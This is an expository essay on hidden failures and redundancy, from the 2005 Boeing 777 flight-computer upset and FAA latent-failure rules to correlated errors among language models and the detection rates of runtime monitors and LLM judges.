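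The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle then increased thrust, and he reduced it manually. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the aircraft pitched up again and climbed 2,000 feet. They flew back by hand and landed 35 minutes after the upset began.

A comparison function in the primary flight computer kept the first pitch-up from being worse. It checked the reference unit's accelerations against those from the secondary unit and limited the values that reached the flight controls. The designers had added it in case the reference unit produced bad data. Analysis and testing then indicated that this could not happen, which made the function seem unnecessary, but Boeing kept it.

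Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, argue that the redundancy hid the aircraft's condition from the people responsible for it. They accept that masking has benefits, such as a lighter workload for crews and longer intervals between repairs. But it allowed the airline to fly the aircraft for years with part of its safety margin gone, and it left the crew unprepared. The pilots did not know which displays to trust. Boeing supplied a checklist for unreliable airspeed on its other types but left it out for the 777, because the redundant design was supposed to make the situation impossible.

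"Masking" describes only part of what went wrong, because the equipment had correctly detected and isolated the first failure. The software then lost that information when it restarted, and the airline had a record of the failure but was not required to act on it. Because the failure was not repaired, detecting it in 2001 was of little use by 2005.

Testing had not revealed the software fault either. Exposing it would have required an accelerometer that failed with a high reading, a restart, and a second large failure while the first reading stayed high. The ATSB reports that nobody had tested this sequence. Two accelerometers had failed in each of four other units of the same type, but nobody reported bad data because none of the failed accelerometers gave a similarly high reading.

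Within a month, US regulators ordered airlines to go back to version 3 of the software. The manufacturer later issued a corrected version, which it tested by making several parts fail and then switching the power off and on. Boeing also advised airlines not to fly with a broken secondary unit. Until then, airlines could do so, and a 777 could have taken off without the data that limited the harm in this case.

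### The US rule on latent failures

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule in force since 26 September 2024, tightened the requirements for hidden failures in new designs of large aircraft. In it, the FAA concedes that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. European regulators had adopted similar requirements in 2020.

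Under §25.1309(b)(4), the manufacturer must eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical, and otherwise minimise how long it can stay latent. A latent failure is significant if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more other specific failures or events. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet the normal safety targets even with the latent failure present.

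The FAA first proposed a rule limiting the probability of every significant latent failure to 1/1000 between inspections. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where an accident needed three, four or five failures together, and the FAA moved the limit out of the rule and into its guidance. That guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives one acceptable way to comply as keeping the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000. A part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour would need a check at least every 1,000 hours. The product is the probability that the part has failed just before a check, so the average probability is half as large. Another way to comply is to show that the failure cannot stay latent for more than one flight.

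The stricter paragraph, §25.1309(b)(5), applies when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could be latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that

1. further fault tolerance is impractical;
2. once any single latent failure has happened, the average probability of a catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is "remote", which the guidance puts on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
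3. the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

These conditions apply in addition to the general requirement that a catastrophic condition be "extremely improbable", on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The table shows why that requirement is not enough by itself, since all four designs meet it.

| Probability that the latent failure is present | Rate of the second failure, per flight hour | Acceptable under conditions 2 and 3? |
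|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10⁻⁸ | No, the latent failure is too likely |
| 1/1000 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 1/10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | No, the second failure is too likely |

In the first design, one aircraft in ten would be flying with a latent failure, and one more failure would cause a catastrophe. In the last design, hardly any aircraft would have the latent failure, but those that did would face a catastrophe about once in 1,000 hours. Neither problem is visible in an average over the whole fleet.

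The FAA considers proof tests, or periodic checks for latent failures, undesirable where practical and reliable monitoring could replace them. Where monitoring is impractical, it prefers automatic power-up checks or checks by pilots to maintenance checks at long intervals. It makes an exception for complicated work that a mechanic might get wrong beside the runway, which may be safer to do later in a workshop.

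The guidance also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer must deal with common causes before multiplying two small probabilities.

These limits would not necessarily have prevented the 2005 upset. They restrict how often hardware may fail and how long it may stay failed. The reference unit's software error had been there from the start and had no failure rate to put into the product. The FAA relies on disciplined development to address such errors because it considers exhaustive testing of complex systems impossible or impractical.

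### What would a proof test be for a learned system?

A proof test of a valve works because the crew knows what the valve should do, can make it do that, and can assume that a valve that passes is as good as new. Calculating the probability of a hidden failure also requires assuming that failures arise over time, so that each test resets that probability to zero.

A system that names ships in photographs can be tested on photographs whose correct names are already known. Its faults mostly date from training, so if it takes a certain kind of ferry for a warship today, it probably did so on the day it went into service. Repeating last year's test on an unchanged system would mainly repeat last year's results, and testing twice as often would not halve the time that faults stay hidden. The faults this test misses are most like the tenth of valve failures that the valve test misses, which stay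 hidden until somebody replaces the unit. An engineer can estimate that fraction for the valve from what the test leaves out, but for the ship-naming system it depends on how well the test photographs represent those the system will be used on.

Some risk does build up over time. As shipyards launch new kinds of ship and ports install new cameras, an unchanged system can make more mistakes each year. Regular tests on recent photographs could reveal this and come closer to a true proof test, if somebody supplies the correct names.

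The ship-naming system is also harder to repair than a valve. A fitter who replaces a valve's broken spring restores the valve to a known state without changing its other parts. Replacing the ship-naming system with a fresh copy would restore the same fault. Developers can instead train it further on photographs of the ferries it gets wrong, but this adjusts parameters that it also uses for other ships, so it may start to misname some that it used to get right. After this training, its earlier test results are no longer reliable evidence of how it behaves.

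## Do redundant learned systems fail independently?

Once pump B's motor has seized, the pump fails every time it is needed. The ship-naming system, by contrast, names most ships correctly but mistakes certain ferries for warships, and it will keep doing both until somebody changes its parameters. If its developer reports a failure rate of 5 per cent, that is the share of the test photographs it gets wrong. The rate would be higher at a port where ferries are more common than in those photographs.

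A second copy with the same parameters would help if the first copy's computer broke down, but it would misname the same ferries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one model can differ, but they still tend to fail on the same inputs. To guard against wrong names, the port needs a second system that is right where the first is wrong, perhaps one that another company trained on other photographs. If each system misnames 5 per cent of ships, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25 per cent chance that both are wrong about a ship. This calculation is correct only if the second system is no more likely to be wrong on the photographs that the first gets wrong than on the rest.

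### Some inputs are harder than others

Faults in conventional software also date from development and cause failures only on certain inputs. Engineers devised N-version programming to guard against them. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this helps when the teams do not communicate at all.

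They imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write for one specification. θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that get input x wrong, so it measures how difficult the input is. For ship naming, the population would be all the systems that developers might train for the job.

Pick one program at random and run it on a random input from ordinary use. It fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now pick two programs independently and run both on the same input. For a given x, both fail with probability θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

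P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and is zero only if (almost) all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Suppose θ is 0.001 on 90 per cent of inputs and 0.1 on the other 10 per cent. The average difficulty is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and its square is 0.000119. But E[θ²] is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001, about 8.4 times as large. The table also includes a majority vote of three, which fails with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³].

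| Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent | With easy and hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| Two versions, both wrong | 119 | 1,001 |
| Three versions, majority wrong | 354 | 2,803 |

Voting still removes about three-quarters of the failures, but independence would have removed 97 per cent.

Whether versions fail independently depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on how often the versions fail. If every input made a tenth of the possible versions fail (θ = 0.1), versions chosen at random would fail often but independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on only two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the vote's failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Because some inputs are harder than others,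 it takes 17.

Majority voting raises the chance of failure on any input where more than half, but not all, of the population fails. If θ(x) is 0.6, a single version fails on x 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three versions fails 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among very many versions nearly always fails. With enough such inputs, adding versions can make a system less reliable, even if the average version seldom fails. If no input causes more than half of the population to fail, a vote is on average at least as reliable as one randomly chosen version.

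These results are averages over many possible choices of versions, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. For learned systems, the model may also underestimate how often versions fail together, because it assumes that they are drawn independently from the population. If two developers train on much of the same data, or one trains a system on the outputs of the other's, their systems may share errors that the difficulty of the task would not explain.

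Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and a version made by method A fails together with one made by method B with probability

E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, so deliberate diversity can in principle make simultaneous failures rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the tenth of inputs that is hard for method A is easy for method B, and the reverse. Both versions then fail on about 21 inputs per million, compared with 119 under independence. If inputs that are hard for A are as likely as other inputs to be hard for B, the covariance is zero and the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Miller conclude that diverse methods lower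 the probability of simultaneous failure, but a formula can't show whether different inputs are hard for two real methods.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted a version once it had passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each version because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million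 random inputs and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when we would expect about 126 if they failed independently. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

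Versions written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, their failure rates imply that they would have failed together about once in three million tests.

Some of the shared faults came from the mathematics of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong with a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard, or that compilers and tests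 may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem they tested. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson object to calculating the reliability of N-version programming as if the versions failed independently, but they don't claim that the method fails.

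### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied whether these versions fail independently. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. A program, or a group of programs voting on each test, counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

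Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with what the same programs would have gained if they had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five.

They also scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. Sharing two gives a score of about 1.6, and sharing all three gives 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72 per cent did on edge cases.

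The higher scores suggest that versions fail together most on unusual inputs, where an engineer would most want a second opinion. But the score also grows with the number of tests. Complete overlap scores 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21, and the problems had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Some of the rise from 2.04 to 3.39 therefore comes from the larger number of tests rather than stronger correlation.

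The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem required working out how values on a grid connect, and 34 programs failed it in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same underlying fault, which was that they used overall quantities such as the grid's size but not the arrangement of the values. Programs can therefore fail on different tests because of the same underlying fault.

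Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their cost. They think contest problems make independent failures more likely, because precise specifications leave little for several models to misread in the same way.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two programs that fail the same test may still produce different outputs, which a voter or a comparison can use to detect the failure. If they produce the same wrong output, comparing them won't reveal the error. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to measure how often this happens.

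*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 ten-option questions. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied widely, from 23 to 100 per cent, with all 37 models choosing the same wrong answer on some questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models and also found substantial agreement on wrong answers. In one set of results, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines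 AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend.

How capability affects shared errors seems to depend on the task and the measure. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both failed, stronger models were more likely to choose the same wrong option. If that holds generally, the strongest models would be the least useful as backups for one another. But in the code experiment, Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests, and stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than weaker ones did. Both findings can be true if stronger models fail together less often but agree more when they do. Errors in an answer key could also produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, because capable models would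 all give the true answer and all be marked wrong.

More recent models still share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a score that is zero when two models share only as many wrong answers as chance would predict. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. Pairs with less similar writing shared fewer errors, but even the most different pairs shared more than chance would predict. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different.

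The clearest recent example of voting comes from law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. (Manrique and colleagues don't define this measure in detail. If it includes questions that only one model got wrong, the figure overstates the agreement.)

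A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with about 74.6 per cent for the average model. But the best model scored 90.5 per cent, and three others also beat the vote. If models with the same accuracies had failed independently, the majority would have been right at least 98 per cent of the time. The vote therefore achieved at most about two-fifths of the improvement over the average model that independence would have given, about the same fraction as in the code experiment.

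There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One of the five depended on an official document that the prompt did not include, and another was ambiguous. Some shared failures therefore come from the question, just as a bad specification may lead several teams to write the same wrong program.

### When every model is wrong

If every model is wrong on a question, choosing among their answers cannot produce the right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of such questions β. Any method that returns one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. This limit applies to majority voting and to a router, which picks one model for each question, but not to a method that composes a new answer from several wrong ones.

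Chen's figures come from pools of different sizes.

| Task | Models in the pool | Questions that every model got wrong | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 |
| Harder competition mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 0.044 |
| Difficult programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 |
| Graduate-level science, free answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 0.127 |
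| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| Mixture of easier question sets | 15 | 16 of 480 | 0.033 |
| Harder multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 15 | 6 of 200 | 0.030 |

Adding a model to a pool can only lower β or leave it unchanged, so a higher β on a task tested with 18 models than on one tested with 67 does not show that the first task is harder. The counts are also small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for MATH-500 runs from 0.030 to 0.081. Still, if the 67 models failed independently, even one failure shared by all of them would be extremely unlikely unless every model was nearly always wrong, and there were 17 such failures here.

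On MATH-500, the best model was right 83.6 per cent of the time. At least one of the 67 models was right 94.8 per cent of the time (1 − β), so perfect selection among them could add no more than 11.2 percentage points.

The two science rows use questions from the same set. Without the answer options, about one question in eight was too hard for every model in the smaller pool. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, though part of the difference must come from the larger pool and from guessing. In a pool of 52 models, at least one will often pick the right one of four options by luck. The free-answer figure also depends on the marking, which Chen gave to a panel of five language models. The number of questions that every model failed ranges from 3 of 79, if one judge's approval is enough for an answer to count as correct, to 19, if all five judges must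 approve.

Researchers commonly describe shared errors by the correlation between pairs of models. Chen shows that these pairwise correlations cannot determine β for three or more models, using an example in which three models are each wrong on half the questions.

- In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on the other three-quarters.
- In the other, exactly one is wrong on three-quarters of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter.

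In both cases, any pair is wrong together on a quarter of the questions, the rate that independence predicts for a pair. Yet β is zero in the first case and a quarter in the second. The pairwise figures also do not determine the result of a majority vote, which is right on a quarter of the questions in the first case and three-quarters in the second.

Estimates of β based on pairwise correlation were too low. Chen fitted a standard statistical model in which one shared factor, such as question difficulty, accounts for all the correlation between models. For the 67 models on MATH-500, it predicted a β of 0.021, but the observed value was about 2.5 times as high. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 0.023. The gap was absent for pools of two and grew as Chen added models. This suggests that nearly the whole pool fails on a few questions, a pattern that comparing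 models two at a time does not reveal. The 2.5 ratio rests on the same 17 questions and has an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 3.4.

### Why the best single model can beat a vote

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members fail independently. Suppose model A is right 95 per cent of the time and models B and C are each right 75 per cent of the time. B and C correct A's mistakes when both are right, which happens on 0.05 × 0.75² = 2.8 per cent of questions. They outvote A when it is right and they give the same wrong answer, which happens on at most 0.95 × 0.25² = 5.9 per cent. If B and C always give the same answer when both are wrong, the vote is right 91.9 per cent of the time, about three percentage points less than A alone.

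When three systems A, B and C vote on an answer, shared errors make B and C wrong together more often, and make it less likely that both are right when A is wrong. If A is right and B and C give the same wrong answer, they outvote A, whereas two different wrong answers would leave a three-way split.

Chen tested voting in all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder questions and 2 points on the easier ones. In the code experiment, the strongest pair had a reliability of 0.97 when voting, compared with 0.98 for the better model alone.

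Mixing models can still help. In the code experiment, groups of three programs from different models achieved 0.44 of the gain available if failures were independent, compared with 0.27 for groups from a single model. With five programs, the figures were 0.44 and 0.24. In groups of three, each of the 12 models did better on this measure when combined with other models than with more of its own programs. Single-model groups of three had higher raw reliability (0.92 against 0.90), but Nogueira and colleagues attribute that to the strong models, which passed the initial filter more often and so supplied more of those groups.

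Chen found a similar advantage after matching the models for quality. On MMLU-Pro, a vote among different models of similar accuracy beat a vote among repeated answers from the best of them by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant. Diversity therefore helps most clearly when it does not require adding much weaker models.

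An operator also needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best. Manrique and colleagues identified the best model from the same 305 questions on which they compared it with the vote. An operator without such questions can expect to do better with the vote, which scored 84.3 per cent, than with a model picked at random, which would average 74.6 per cent. An operator who has tested the models on questions like those they will face, and found one clearly better, has less reason to let the others outvote it.

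### Detecting errors by comparing answers

Operators can also use a second model to check the first by running both and investigating whenever they disagree. They don't need to know the correct answers, so the check can continue while the system is in use. Knight and Leveson describe an early example on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and any large, lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to fly on and land safely.

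Comparison notices an error only if the other model gives a different answer. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that each of two models is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, that both are wrong on 5 per cent, and that their wrong answers match in 60 per cent of those joint errors. Out of 1,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | No |
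| Only model A wrong | 50 | Yes |
| Only model B wrong | 50 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 30 | No |

Model A makes 100 errors and comparison misses 30 of them, so the detection probability d is 0.7. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on only ten inputs. If their wrong answers still matched on 60% of those inputs, comparison would miss six of A's errors, and d would be 0.94.

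The check still has value. When the models agree, the answer is wrong in 30 of 880 cases, or 3.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for model A alone. Agreement therefore makes an error less likely but does not prove the answer right. The check also creates extra work, because the models disagree on 120 inputs, and model A was right on 50 of those.

Comparison also tends to catch fewer errors when there are fewer possible answers. If the only outputs are "launch" and "do not launch", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. In the example, comparison would miss all 50 joint errors, which are half of model A's errors. Open-ended answers can be wrong in different ways, but a shared misconception can still lead both models to the same wrong answer.

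Developers have also proposed testing software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever the versions agree, which saves testers from working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments on multi-version software had used this method. The experimenters could have missed cases where both versions made the same error, because they assumed that the versions failed independently, which would have made such cases rare.

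Improving both models can make comparison a less effective detector. Suppose that each model is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 inputs, and that 30 of these errors are joint. Developers then remove 40 of the 70 errors that each model makes alone, but none of the joint errors. Comparison still misses the 30 joint errors, which are now half of model A's 60 errors, so d, the share of A's errors that comparison detects, falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

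## Can a monitor notice when a learned system is wrong?

Comparing two models catches an error only when their answers differ, so developers also look for other signs of trouble. A monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a running system and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. A monitor for the ship-naming system could use the system's confidence in a name or the variation between several answers about one photograph. It could also test whether the photograph resembles the training data, pass the answer to a second model for review, or apply a rule, such as that no ship is longer than its berth.

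A monitor that flags every answer has a detection probability, d, of 1 and is useless. So d means little without the false-alarm rate, f, the share of correct answers that the monitor flags.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose the system misnames 1 per cent of ships, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 get a wrong name and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct answers, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real. In general, if π is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

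dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors flagged per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but its alarms become less useful as the system improves because there are fewer errors to find among the correct answers. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

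The absence of an alarm is still informative, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged answers are wrong, about one in 1,000, compared with one in 100 among all the answers. Whether that improvement justifies 585 alarms depends on how the system has to respond to each one. A clerk can check 585 photographs in an afternoon, but a car that braked hard at every false alarm would be dangerous.

### Confidence and repeated answers

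A language model builds an answer word by word from probabilities, so a monitor can treat an answer as suspect if the model gave its words low probabilities. The monitor can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability the model assigns to "yes". Or it can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the last idea in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). Their method groups the answers by meaning and calculates

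H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If a model dates a bridge to 1932 in six answers out of ten, to 1934 in three and to 1930 in one, H is 0.90. If all ten answers give 1932, H is zero, even if the bridge opened in 1950. The method can therefore detect only unstable errors, which change from one answer to the next. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls the consistent ones "stubborn", and points out that for them the lack of disagreement is a false sign of accuracy.

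Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and classed the error as consistent if all of them had the same meaning. They then tested several detectors on each kind of error using AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

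AUROC covers every alarm threshold, so it does not give a single detection rate. The last two columns below convert it into a detection rate for an operator who accepts 5 per cent false alarms. The conversion assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, so these percentages are rough. The results are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answering science questions.

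| Signal | AUROC, unstable errors | AUROC, consistent errors | Rough detection rate, unstable | Rough detection rate, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 36% | 12% |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 26% | 12% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 51% | 4% |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 | 65% | 31% |
| Probes of two models combined | 0.94 | 0.87 | 71% | 47% |

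Semantic entropy is the best of the first three signals at detecting unstable errors, but it is no better than guessing at detecting consistent ones. A probe, which is a small classifier that developers train to recognise errors from the model's internal activity, does better. However, training it requires answers already labelled right or wrong, and its score on consistent errors falls from 0.79 to 0.73 when the training questions are trivia instead of science.

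The last row adds a probe of a second model, which reads the first model's answer. This helps because different models shared few consistent errors in this study. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which one Qwen model made a consistent error. This overlap is far smaller than on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because free answers can be wrong in more ways.

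As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, unstable errors became much rarer, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors, but semantic entropy detects a smaller share of them. Tan and colleagues did not test the largest models now in use.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap for another small Llama model. About 12 per cent of the model's false answers to reading-comprehension questions were identical in all ten attempts. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which changes the system so that the monitor can detect its errors more easily. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) instead changes the input, to find which part of it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

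### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also ignore the answer and test whether the input resembles the training data. For the ship-naming system, it might flag a photograph taken in thick fog. It would miss the ferries that the system mistakes for warships if the training data contained plenty of ferries like them. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the system named a ship correctly despite the fog.

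*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost when the monitor rejects outputs.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a system that helps aircraft land by camera. On deliberately corrupted images, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs was highly active across most kinds and degrees of corruption, made the system much safer and left little residual hazard. A second kind of monitor had given similar safety gains to the others on ordinary images while reducing availability much less, but it did clearly worse on the corrupted ones. The paper therefore suggests filtering out clearly unfamiliar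 images first and leaving the finer decisions about the rest to the second monitor. Using several kinds of monitor together gave nearly the sum of their separate safety gains, though each one reduced availability further. An engineer cannot put these measures into the formula for the share of real alarms, because they are not detection and false-alarm rates.

### Rules about permitted outputs

A rule needs no knowledge of the right answer, only of what a right answer cannot be. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitoring framework called FAME on this principle. Engineers first write each safety requirement as a formula about signals over time, for example

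G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8)).

G means "always" and F means "at some point in this interval". The formula requires that whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the system's confidence in that classification exceeds 0.8 within a tenth of a second. Software turns the formula into a small program that checks the system's outputs as they arrive. If the outputs break the rule, the program triggers a response that engineers have verified separately, such as slowing the car, stopping it or switching to a simpler controller. It also logs the case so that developers can retrain the system or correct the rule.

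Yang and Wang tested one rule on one pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the frames in which a pedestrian was within 30 metres. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult runs, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

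The detection rate is 94 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 99. The interval for the false-alarm rate is zero to 3.6 per cent of runs, and 3.6 per cent would be too high for a car that makes several trips a day. The ordinary runs are also the easy ones, so a fuller test would include how often the monitor raised an alarm in the 69 difficult runs without a failure.

A deeper problem with the 94 per cent is that Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule the monitor checks. The test therefore mainly shows that the monitor applies the rule correctly, and it shows much less about how many dangerous errors the rule covers. In one of the 29 cases, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dropped to 0.6 for three frames, but it never lost the pedestrian.

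In both cases that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply here. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that no true pedestrian may be labeled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road has no such record, so it cannot check the rule.

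Rules work better when the monitor has an independent source of information. For example, Yang and Wang suggest, but have not tested, a rule that a drone must stay within a permitted area according to its satellite position and barometer. The drone's vision system can be confidently wrong about the terrain without affecting either instrument.

### A second model as judge

Developers increasingly ask a second language model whether a system's output is correct. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how well this works for agents that use hospital records. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, here by looking up laboratory results and ordering drugs.

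Ghafouri started with 193 correct sequences of actions and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error. The errors included ordering ten times the right dose, using another patient's record, and skipping a laboratory check required before the order. Six judges reviewed the correct and faulty versions separately. A judge's discrimination is the share of faulty versions it flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

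The table averages over the six judges, with the same step-by-step instructions each time.

| What the judge receives | Discrimination, errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, errors that change it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The hospital record's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
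| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

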